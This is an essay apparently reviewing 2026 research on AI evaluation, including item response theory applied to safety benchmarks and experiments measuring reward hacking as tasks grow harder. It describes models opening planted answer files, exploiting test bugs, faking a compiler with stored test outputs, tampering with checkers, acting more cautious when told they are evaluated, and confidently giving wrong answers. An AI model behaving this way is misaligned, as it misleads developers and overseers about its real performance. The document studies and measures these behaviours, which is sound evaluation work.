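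An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), did separate these outcomes. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, also writing in Nature, sorted answers from three model families into correct, wrong and avoidant (the model refused or hedged). They then compared the results with how difficult people found the questions.

Questions that were easy for people were generally easier for the models too. But even the larger and more extensively trained models made mistakes at every level of difficulty, and people couldn't be relied on to notice those mistakes at any level. Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Later models avoided fewer and gave plausible wrong answers much more often, including on difficult questions where people frequently overlooked the error. Developers had encouraged this by trying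 to build models that rarely decline a user's request.

An accuracy figure alone would have shown mainly the improvement. The breakdown showed that the models now gave wrong answers to some questions they would previously have avoided, and that people often missed the errors on difficult questions. In AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, co-author Wout Schellaert argues that user supervision is not the solution, because people rely too much on the models and fail to recognise wrong results.

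Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples in which models that the study had not covered, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also attempted questions that were beyond them instead of declining. The problem had therefore not disappeared by late 2024, but the researchers describe the examples as anecdotal, so they don't show how often it occurred. Developers have since replaced all these models. To find out how today's models behave, an evaluator would have to count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately at each level of difficulty.

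Evaluators should check a model's confidence in the same way. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the questions it answers with 80% confidence. A model can look well calibrated on average and still have serious faults. GPT-4o answered 71% of the ADeLe questions correctly, so if it had given every answer a confidence of 71%, it would have looked perfectly calibrated overall. It would still have been overconfident on the hard questions, where a user most needs a warning, and underconfident on the easy ones.

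One of ADeLe's scales rates how far a question requires the solver to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. It was the most informative scale for predicting success. Because it rates questions rather than answers, it doesn't measure whether a model that failed had admitted to being unsure.

The predictions could be useful even for a model that never indicates that it can't answer a question. Zhou and colleagues suggest rating each incoming question and, if it seems too hard for the model, declining to answer or passing it to a person. This would work best on familiar kinds of question, since the predictions are less accurate on new benchmarks.

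### Temptation and harm

ADeLe's scales describe what a solver needs to know and be able to do. They leave out features of a task that might lead a model to misbehave. For example, two otherwise identical programming tasks could get the same levels on all 18 scales even if only one lets the model cheat by editing the tests that check its work. Similarly, a question about making a medicine and one about making a poison could require the same level of chemistry knowledge.

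The profiles could still help explain misbehaviour. If a model cheated mainly on tasks whose demands exceeded its abilities, that would suggest it cheats when it can't succeed honestly. If it cheated just as often on tasks well within its abilities, an evaluator would have to look for another cause.

Zhou and colleagues encourage other researchers to write rubrics for propensities and values. *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, an essay by one of the study's secondary authors, describes this extension as particularly exciting for safety research. These rubrics may be harder to write than rubrics for knowledge. People broadly agree on what makes a chemistry question advanced, but a rubric for temptation would have to grade features that tempt some models but not others.

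## Safety benchmarks and what makes a safety question difficult

Few rubrics exist for grading how strongly a task elicits misbehavior from a model. But researchers have many models' responses to thousands of safety questions, and in 2026 several groups used item response theory (IRT) to estimate each question's difficulty from those responses. They count a safe response as a correct answer, so a higher difficulty means that even relatively safe models tend to respond unsafely (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 2026).

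A safety question's measured difficulty doesn't show why models fail it. Suppose only 20% of models refuse to help with a scam email. The scam may be hard to recognize from the request, developers may not have trained their models to refuse such requests, or the program that marks the responses may misclassify some refusals as compliance. The measured difficulty would be the same in all three cases.

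The measured difficulty of a safety question can be the reverse of its difficulty as a task. The WMDP benchmark asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, chemistry or computer systems, and safety evaluators count a correct answer as unsafe. The "hardest" WMDP questions are therefore the ones that most models answer correctly, which are also the easiest as science questions.

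Evaluators can also derive the difficulty of behaving well from the task itself. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who argued that a model can have too much or too little of a propensity, give the example of a model that prefers red objects and has to choose the pot with more money. A slight preference for red is enough to make the model choose wrongly if the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, but it would take a strong preference if the blue pot held $200. They had a language model grade questions this way from written rubrics, so the grades do not depend on how other models answered.

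### Eight benchmarks and three factors

The largest IRT study of safety benchmarks comes from two independent researchers and two at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 language models to 5,255 questions in eight benchmarks. They dropped questions that every model passed or every model failed, along with some that had no valid answers, which left 5,067:

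| Benchmark | What it rewards | Questions | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 296 | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | 438 | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | 676 | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | 1,318 | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 817 | Truthfulness |
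| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | 802 | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | 520 | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests that may be harmful in context | 200 | Contextual harm |

Their version of IRT also gives each question a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. This parameter is hard to estimate with so few models. If all the models above a certain ability happen to pass a question and all those below it fail, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite.

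Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore added assumptions that pull extreme values towards typical ones. To test this, they split the models into two halves and found the 25 most discriminating questions for the first half. On HarmBench, those questions kept 76% of their discrimination in the second half, compared with 38% without the assumptions.

They fitted each benchmark separately, which gave every model eight ability scores. They then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. Among the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%.

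HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked the models similarly (correlation 0.89). Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging the three benchmarks cancels part of what they measure. If an average consists mostly of tests that reward refusal, a model can also raise it by refusing more of everything.

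The evidence for at least two factors is strong, but some statistical criteria favour two over three. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the factors by looking at which benchmarks grouped together, and not all the names fit well. For example, Do-Not-Answer tests refusals but falls under the truthfulness factor.

The third factor may partly reflect the scoring method. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by searching for set phrases. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that a shared design feature, such as the scoring format, sometimes made benchmarks agree more closely than a shared subject did.

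### Short tests and unusual answers

Once evaluators know the difficulty and discrimination of each question, they can pick the most informative ones:

information = discrimination² × P × (1 − P)

A question with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25 units of information if the model has a 50% chance of passing it, but only about 0.05 if the chance is 95%. An adaptive test re-estimates the model's ability after each answer and then selects the most informative remaining question.

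Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten questions chosen this way, or about 1 to 3% of each benchmark, to rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard almost as the full benchmark did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. They also built a fixed 25-question test for each of the three factors, which ranked models with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of the same size had correlations of 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection mattered mainly for truthfulness.

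Spagliardi and colleagues reduced the number of questions even further on AIR-Bench 2024, where six of the 5,694 questions gave a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. On HarmBench, however, they found that randomly chosen questions worked about as well as adaptively chosen ones.

Short tests are good for ranking models but poor for finding where they fail. An adaptive test skips questions that the model will almost certainly pass, such as an undisguised request for bomb-making instructions, but a failure on one of those may be the most alarming result.

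IRT can also flag a model whose answers don't fit its estimated ability. Suppose two models each pass six of ten questions. One passes the six easiest, as expected, while the other fails the four easiest and passes the rest. The second pattern is very unlikely under the fitted curves. A person-fit statistic measures this mismatch.

To test the idea, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They set the alarm so that it also flagged 10% of normal models. It caught 90% of runs in which the model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase made it cautious. When the model was extra cautious on every question, the alarm caught only 35% of runs, because the answers looked like those of an ordinary, stricter model. Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate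 caught 84% of these runs, and the two checks together caught 94 to 97% of each kind of run.

If 5 of 100 models behaved more cautiously on certain test questions, the person-fit check would flag nearly all 5 but also about 10 of the others, so most alarms would be false. A model trained to evade the check would probably be harder to catch than one following an instruction.

A third check compares a model's answers with stored ones, which can reveal that a company has replaced the model behind an online service. Using 500 questions per model, the check correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

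### Reasoning mistaken for safety

The eight benchmarks included no general reasoning tests, so the study could not show how much reasoning ability explained the safety scores. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) used the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Its version of IRT estimates several abilities for each model and lets performance on a question depend on more than one of them.

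Ai2 did not give the method any information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how strongly some of the benchmarks correlated with each. The safety column gives the correlations without their signs because the direction of such a dimension is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | General reasoning | Safety (size only) |
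|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| StrongReject | Harmful requests | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ tests whether models rely on stereotypes, but its scores correlate strongly with general reasoning ability and barely with safety. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and answering it requires keeping track of who did what as well as avoiding assumptions about age. A model could therefore lose points because it misread the question.

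An earlier study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), helps explain the result by separating two kinds of BBQ question. Scores had a correlation of 0.77 with general capability on questions that give the evidence needed to answer, and −0.37 on ambiguous questions, where the right response is that nobody can tell. Questions of the first kind largely test reading, so the ambiguous ones are better for detecting bias.

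Desai and colleagues also found that BBQ accuracy agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. They add that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so a developer could report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reading.

On WMDP, safety scores fall as reasoning improves, because a model that doesn't know the hazardous facts gets credit for safety. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that fails can also look safe, as the phone agents that did nothing useful did. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score but the second-lowest score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Its safety score alone can't show whether it refused the harmful tasks or failed at them.

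A single average can hide all these differences. Suppose three models take a safety suite made up of three equally weighted tests (in per cent):

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers truthfully | Answers bias questions correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| B | 65 | 90 | 70 | 75 |
| C | 65 | 65 | 95 | 75 |

Model A is strict, B is truthful and C may simply be better at understanding the questions. C complies with 35% of harmful requests and A with 10%, but someone who saw only the average scores would consider them equally safe.

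The same mixture can occur within one benchmark. WildJailbreak contains 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that test for excessive refusal. Ai2 found that the harmful prompts mainly measured safety, while the harmless ones tended to measure general reasoning. By accounting for such differences, BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the answers that Ai2 had held back, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average score on the benchmark.

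### The case for IRT and its limits

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that leading AI companies and evaluators adopt IRT. Short tests would let developers check safety throughout training instead of only before release, and would let auditors with small budgets test more models. The analysis also shows which benchmarks are redundant and which should not be averaged together.

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that IRT can separate models that all score near the maximum. On one benchmark of 1,000 questions, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The advantage over ordinary scores is limited, because scores of 95.7% and 99.9% already separate a model with 43 failures from a model with 1. On all six of their benchmarks, the IRT ranking had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the ranking by ordinary scores.

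IRT is much weaker as an explanation of unsafe behaviour because its difficulties, like model-based difficulties in general, are circular. A request counts as a hard item because many models complied with it, so its difficulty can't explain why they complied.

A question's measured difficulty also depends on which models are tested, so Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating it as a property of the question. If developers train their next models to recognise a particular disguise, questions that use it will become easier even though their wording is the same. Ai2's models all date from March 2025 or earlier, so its results may not hold for current ones.

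Relationships between benchmarks can also change with the sample of models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores among seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 among 18 models.

Some apparent difficulty is measurement noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeated TruthfulQA on the same online models, the typical model's score changed on 25% of the questions. On Do-Not-Answer, which uses a more stable scoring program, it changed on 2.8%.

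An evaluator can't tell from a question's IRT difficulty which of its features caused models to fail. To find out whether disguise is responsible, for example, the evaluator would have to give models the same request in plain and disguised forms and compare the results.

### One pass rate for many kinds of harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader criticism of what safety benchmarks measure. It reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. HarmBench, for instance, reports one overall rate of successful attacks across very different kinds of harm.

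IRT does not fix this, because it usually starts from the same pass-or-fail results. A question about a mild insult and one about a weapon can have the same difficulty and discrimination, and would then count equally towards a model's estimated safety.

Yu and colleagues suggest also taking account of how often people make each kind of request. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that fall into that category. Their data for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, give these results:

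| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last column follows their formula. Their published figures for the last two categories, equivalent to 1,150 and 120, do not match it and appear to be mistakes.

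The model refuses a larger share of sexual requests than of violent ones, but it would fail to refuse almost six times as many sexual requests because people make them far more often. The calculation leaves out severity, so it doesn't show that sexual content is the greater danger. It also assumes that real requests are as difficult to handle safely as the benchmark's. If most real requests are blunter than the test prompts, the model might refuse more of them, and the estimates would be too high. To correct for this, evaluators would need to know the refusal rate at each level of difficulty and how common each level is in real use.

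## Reward hacking on harder games and larger coding jobs

METR checks its runs for reward hacking but does not appear to publish a hack rate by task length. Four experiments from 2026 report how cheating varies with task difficulty or size. Cheating increased with the difficulty of simple games, the time computer tasks take and the size of the program a model has to write. In a set of prediction problems, cheating fell as the amount of data grew.

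A model might cheat more on harder tasks for at least three reasons:

- honest success is less likely, so the model has more to gain from a shortcut
- runs are longer, so the model has more time to find a shortcut or to give up on honest work
- there are more openings, meaning ways to satisfy the checks without doing the work

Each reason calls for a different remedy. If models cheat because they can't succeed honestly, developers could train them to report failure instead. If models cheat because larger tasks offer more loopholes, the people who design the checks have to close them. A hack rate that rises with difficulty doesn't show which reason applies, because harder tasks usually also take longer and have more parts.

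### Planted shortcuts in three games

Researchers usually detect cheating by having a person or an AI judge read the record of what a model did, but both make mistakes. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on such judgments by planting the shortcuts themselves. They used TextArena, a collection of text-based games, and gave each model access to a small simulated file system containing a file with the answer and a copy of the game's code with a deliberate bug. A program recorded a hack whenever the model opened the answer file or exploited the bug.

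They set three games to five levels of difficulty:

| Game | What changes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle (guess a five-letter word) | Guesses allowed | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi (move a stack of disks between pegs) | Disks | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle (slide numbered tiles into order) | Random moves in the shuffle | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 50 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5-Codex, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each played every game 10 times at each difficulty level, for 750 games in total. The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Ten runs are too few to say much about one model at one level, but a similar pattern across several models and games is less likely to be due to chance.

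The experimenters set the difficulty through the task itself, so a model's cheating can't affect how hard a game is rated. Only one setting changes between levels, and the shortcuts stay the same. In Wordle, the harder versions also allow fewer turns, so a rise in the hack rate there can't come from longer play or more chances to cheat. The likely cause is the lower chance of honest success. Tower of Hanoi is less informative because the shortest solution grows from 7 moves with three disks to 127 with seven.

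Some of the models' recorded reasoning fits this explanation. In one Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the files for leaks while noting that it was unlikely to deduce the word with one guess left.

The hack rate probably includes some innocent behaviour. The prompt allowed models to use the file system without restricting what they could read, so a model might open the answer file out of curiosity. Roth and colleagues argue that most hacks were deliberate, because models often described what they were doing as cheating and repeated it in later games. Curiosity would also have to increase with difficulty to explain the trend.

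Threatening prompts had little effect on hacking. The prompts ranged from a plain instruction to win, to promises of rewards and punishments, to a claim that the model's existence depended on winning. Claude and Gemini even hacked less under more pressure. A threat makes losing worse but not more likely, so this result suggests that models respond more to their chance of winning than to the stakes. Telling models to follow the rules, or explicitly forbidding hacks, lowered the hack rate of all five models, but none of these instructions eliminated hacking.

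The hack rate also depends on how much effort the shortcut takes. In a separate Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues hid the answer file at six levels of difficulty, from giving its location in the prompt to encrypting it among many other files. Models hacked less as the file became harder to reach. Qwen and Kimi always opened it when the prompt gave its location, and never at any other level.

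### Terminal tasks and one frequent cheater

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to more realistic work. Terminal Bench has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as recovering a damaged database or training a text classifier. They added a folder to each task with the reference solution and the tests, along with a note explaining that these files were for checking the benchmark. A monitor recorded any access to the files. Five models attempted every task under five different prompts, making 2,225 runs.

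The difficulty analysis covers the runs in which the prompt warned of a possible vulnerability and asked the model to avoid it. Each task's difficulty rating is based on the average time models took to solve it in other runs, in which the prompt forbade them to read the folder. The 40 easy tasks took up to 5 minutes and the 27 medium ones up to 15. The 22 hard tasks took longer or were not solved by any model. On average, models hacked more on the harder tasks.

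This is a model-based measure of difficulty, but it is less circular than most because the solution times and the hacks come from different runs. However, clock time includes waiting, so a task can count as hard even if it requires little skill. For example, an agent that trains a classifier may spend most of a long run waiting for the computer. Treating unsolved tasks as hard is reasonable, but it puts impossible tasks in the same stratum as slow ones.

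The average over models raises another problem, because one model accounts for almost half of the hacks:

| Model | Runs with a hack | Completed runs | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 87 | 59.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 22 | 88 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 86 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14 | 88 | 15.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 85 | 11.8% |

Gemini could produce a rising trend by itself. Suppose it hacks more on harder tasks and the other four models hack at the same rate on all of them:

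| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45% | 65% | 80% |
| Each of the other four | 17.6% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Average of the five | 23% | 27% | 30% |

With these invented rates, which are consistent with the published totals, the average rises by 7 percentage points even though difficulty affects only one model. Gemini alone could raise the average by at most about 18 points, if it hacked every hard and medium task and almost no easy ones. A larger rise would have to involve at least one other model. Roth and colleagues report the trend only as an average, but they have released records of all the runs, so other researchers could calculate it for each model.

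Gemini hacked 47.7% of the tasks without the warning and more with it. The other four models hacked less when warned, and even less when the prompt described the forbidden files.

### Visible and hidden tests in large programs

In SpecBench, a benchmark of 30 programming tasks, nobody plants a shortcut. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to write whole programs, from a 1,500-line tool that reads data files to a 110,000-line operating system core. The agents could run a set of visible tests as often as they liked. Afterwards, hidden tests checked the same requirements in combination. The measure of reward hacking is

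gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

In one database task, for example, the visible tests checked separately whether the program could select, join and group records. An agent's program passed all of them but only 35% of the hidden tests, which required several of these operations at once, a gap of 65 percentage points.

Difficulty here is the number of lines in a reference solution. Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests at every size, but the gaps widened as the programs grew. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. An average over all 30 tasks would therefore overstate the risk for small projects and understate it for large ones.

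The fit is weak, however, with an R² of 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues explain that some small programs have parts that interact in difficult ways, while some large ones divide neatly. Code size gives a rough idea of the risk for a group of projects but predicts it poorly for any one of them.

They attribute the trend less to the difficulty of writing each part than to the number of ways in which the parts can interact. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs of features, and one with 20 has 190. Tests of single features would only double in number while the possible pairs quadruple. In SpecBench, the visible tests did not even keep up with the amount of code:

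| Size of reference solution | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

An agent working on one of the largest programs therefore had about nine times as much code per visible test as an agent working on one of the smallest. This supports the view that larger programs give agents more opportunity to reward hack, but part of the trend may come from the benchmark's test design. If the number of visible tests had grown in proportion to the code, the gap might have grown more slowly.

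A wide gap between visible and hidden test scores does not always mean that an agent cheated. In the clearest case of cheating, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Instead, it stored the expected results of the visible tests and looked them up. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it replaced the real compiler with the fake one.

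Such deliberate exploits were rare. Agents much more often wrote parts that worked separately but not together, which Zhao and colleagues do not consider deliberate. Weaker models also had wider gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures came from a lack of skill.

Even careful work can leave a gap between visible and hidden test scores. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under continuous human supervision and without using SpecBench's tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. The tests that had guided its development contained only valid programs.

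The gap therefore reflects both ability and safety-relevant behaviour. It is a good measure of how far a developer can trust passing tests, but a poor one of how often agents cheat on purpose. Zhao and colleagues break down the share of deliberate exploits only by agent and by model strength, so we can't tell from their results whether deliberate cheating increases with code size.

### Less hacking with more data

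*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. It tested seven AI agents on prediction problems in which each row of a table lists 50 measurements and the agent has to predict a further value. The agents tried to improve their score on a visible test set. A planted shortcut raised that score but did not work on a hidden set. Two AI judges decided whether each final solution was a hack, and agreed on 93.6% of the runs.

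The agents hacked in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues explain the fall by noting that more data usually makes prediction easier. Treating a higher number of rows as greater difficulty would therefore wrongly suggest that agents cheat less on harder problems.

This effect could be large because of how the data was built. In two of the three problems, the rows come in groups of five near-copies, four for training and one for the visible test. A table of 100 rows therefore has 80 training rows but only about 20 distinct examples, too few for ordinary regression to estimate the effects of 50 measurements. A table of 10,000 rows has about 2,000 distinct examples, which is more than enough, so a further tenfold increase helps much less. The hack rate followed the same pattern, falling by 18 points from 100 to 10,000 rows and by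 only 5 from 10,000 to 100,000.

However, the three problems did not all behave alike, and the amount of data changed more than the difficulty of honest work.

In one problem, every row is labeled with its source, as a sales record might name the customer. An agent can look up earlier values from the same source instead of predicting a new one. The hack rate on this problem did not fall as the data grew. Honest prediction can account for at most 40% of the variation in the values, while the lookup accounts for about three quarters. The lookup is also easy with any amount of data, so the agents had a strong reason to use it even when honest prediction worked as well as it could.

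Another problem has near-copies without labels, so the agent has to find them by comparing rows. Comparing every test row with every training row takes 1,600 comparisons in the smallest table and 1.6 billion in the largest. More data therefore made the shortcut harder and also made honest work easier. The Wordle experiment with the hidden answer file suggests that making the shortcut harder can lower the hack rate on its own.

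In the remaining problem, the values are coin flips, so honest work is equally hopeless at every table size. Luck matters more in small tables. With 20 visible test rows, random guesses score 65% or more about 13% of the time, so an agent that tries many versions will soon find one that looks successful. With 20,000 test rows, random guesses rarely score above 51%. The judges also agreed least on this problem, because they differed on how large a gap to dismiss as noise, and noise is greatest in small tables. Any fall in the hack rate as the tables grow would reflect less opportunity to exploit luck or clearer evidence for the judges.

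BaitBench therefore doesn't contradict the other three experiments. Agents cheated more when scarce data made honest prediction harder, which agrees with the results from the games. But varying the number of rows doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty well, because it also changes how easily the agents can cheat.

### Separating the three explanations

The designs differ in what changes when a task gets harder:

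| Harder version | Honest success | Length of run | Openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle with fewer guesses | Less likely | Fewer turns | Same |
| Tower of Hanoi with more disks | Less likely | More turns | Same |
| Slow or unsolved Terminal Bench tasks | Usually less likely | Longer | Same |
| Larger SpecBench programs | Less likely | More code to write | More |
| BaitBench with fewer rows | Less likely in two problems | Same time limit | Easier to use in two problems |

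Wordle comes closest to isolating the chance of honest success. Evidence from inside models also links cheating to a task going badly. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had three models write short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved cheating. They used the average difference in a model's internal activity between the two kinds of story as a gauge of how badly a task is going. On an impossible coding task, the gauge rose over the ten turns before Qwen3.6-27B cheated and barely moved in runs where it didn't cheat.

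Subtracting the "going badly" pattern from Qwen's activity cut its cheating on one impossible task from 97% of runs to 39%, mostly because the model kept trying honest repairs for longer. Adding the pattern on another task raised cheating from 41% to 87%. These results are stronger evidence that the pattern causes cheating than a correlation with difficulty is, but the changes to the activity were about ten times as large as the natural rise before a hack. The link between the pattern and cheating also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the gauge was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated.

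Other benchmarks show similar trends but control less well for differences other than difficulty. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, counted correct answers to science questions that models reached by invalid shortcuts, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. The rate was 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. But these sets also differ in the kinds of answer they ask for, and short answers that are easy to check encourage guessing. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, also found fewer attempts to cheat on easy coding tasks, but measured difficulty by how much results varied from one try to the next. That variation can also be low on tasks the model has no chance of solving.

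The definition of a hack can make the hack rate rise with difficulty even when models try to cheat about equally often at every level. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes models that had learned to tamper with the program that checks their code. On 353 programming problems, they tried this in 90% to 99% of responses at every level of difficulty. The study's strict definition counts only attempts in which the model's own solution is wrong. Since the models fail more often on harder problems, the strict hack rate rose by about 30 percentage points from the easiest third to the hardest.

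TextArena and Terminal Bench avoid this problem because they count any use of a planted shortcut, whether or not the model could have succeeded without it. SpecBench still has it, because a program shows a gap only if it fails hidden tests. An agent that cheated on an easy task but still wrote a working program would have a gap of zero.

To isolate the effect of run length, researchers have to keep the task the same and let the model work for longer. Roth and colleagues did this by having three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games. The models often played several games before their first hack, and after that they nearly always hacked again. Even a small risk adds up over a long session, so a model with a 5% chance of starting to cheat in each game has a 40% chance of having started by the end of the tenth.

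An appendix to SpecBench reports a similar effect from an earlier study by the same team. Agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. The share of tasks with an apparent improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100, although the tasks and checks had not changed. This increase doesn't show that the agents became more willing to cheat, because they kept choosing the versions that scored best on the visible check, and a longer search is more likely to turn up a version that scores well by luck.

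Longer runs can also give models new opportunities to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) linked tasks into chains of up to seven, with later tasks using the results of earlier ones. Models tended to cheat more on longer chains, most often by inventing an intermediate result to skip a step. Each added task gives them another result to invent, so the chains can't show whether models cheat more because the run is longer or because they have more opportunities. Length is clearly not the only factor, since in chains of five the average cheating rate was 8.1% on realistic tasks and 2.3% on small, simple ones.

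The timing of hacks in Terminal Bench is evidence against a slow build-up to hacking. Half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run, and most came in the first half. Roth and colleagues say these figures cover 160 runs, but their table shows only 113 with a hack under the prompt in question, so it is unclear which runs they included. The early timing suggests many agents find the planted files while first looking around and use them before they have failed at anything. Qwen behaved differently in *Breaking Bad*, but it had to work on an impossible task and got repeated reports of failure.

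The best way to study openings is to change the checks while keeping the task the same. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding visible tests that combined several features. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, as expected if missing tests were the cause. On the compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. They conclude that extra tests help when an agent has the skill but lacks the feedback, and can make things worse when the work is too hard for it. Missing tests and the difficulty of the work therefore each explain part of SpecBench's trend. In Thaman's benchmark, closing openings (for instance, by removing access to files the task didn't require) cut the rate of cheating by 88% without reducing the models' success.

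### Rankings that change with the shortcut

A model that cheats often on one benchmark may cheat rarely on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five models, all except Gemini, on two other benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. In EvilGenie, models solve programming problems and can exploit the tests. All four models cheated on 78% to 100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks and on at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on Terminal Bench but least often on ImpossibleBench.

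Four models are too few for a firm conclusion about rankings, and EvilGenie is of little use for ranking models that almost never cheat on it. But the results from TextArena also differ widely between shortcuts. In a comparison of 12 models, GLM-5.1 opened the hidden answer file in 10% of sessions, but in two-player games it read its opponent's private instructions in 60%. OpenAI's o3 opened the answer file in 29% and never read the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the answer file in 7% of sessions, but it had the highest hack rate on Terminal Bench, where the shortcut was much the same.

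Difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. ImpossibleBench tasks are at the top of the difficulty scale because they cannot be solved honestly, and all four models cheat on them so often that their hack rates can't differ much. Two models with similar rates there could still behave differently on easier tasks, with one cheating as soon as a task becomes demanding and the other only when it is impossible. To tell them apart, an evaluator would have to offer the same shortcut at several levels of difficulty and publish each model's hack rate at each level.

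## Inconsistent errors on questions that need longer reasoning

An evaluator can have a model attempt the same task many times and measure whether it goes wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Hot Mess of AI* with reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The models' errors were least consistent on the questions they reasoned about longest.

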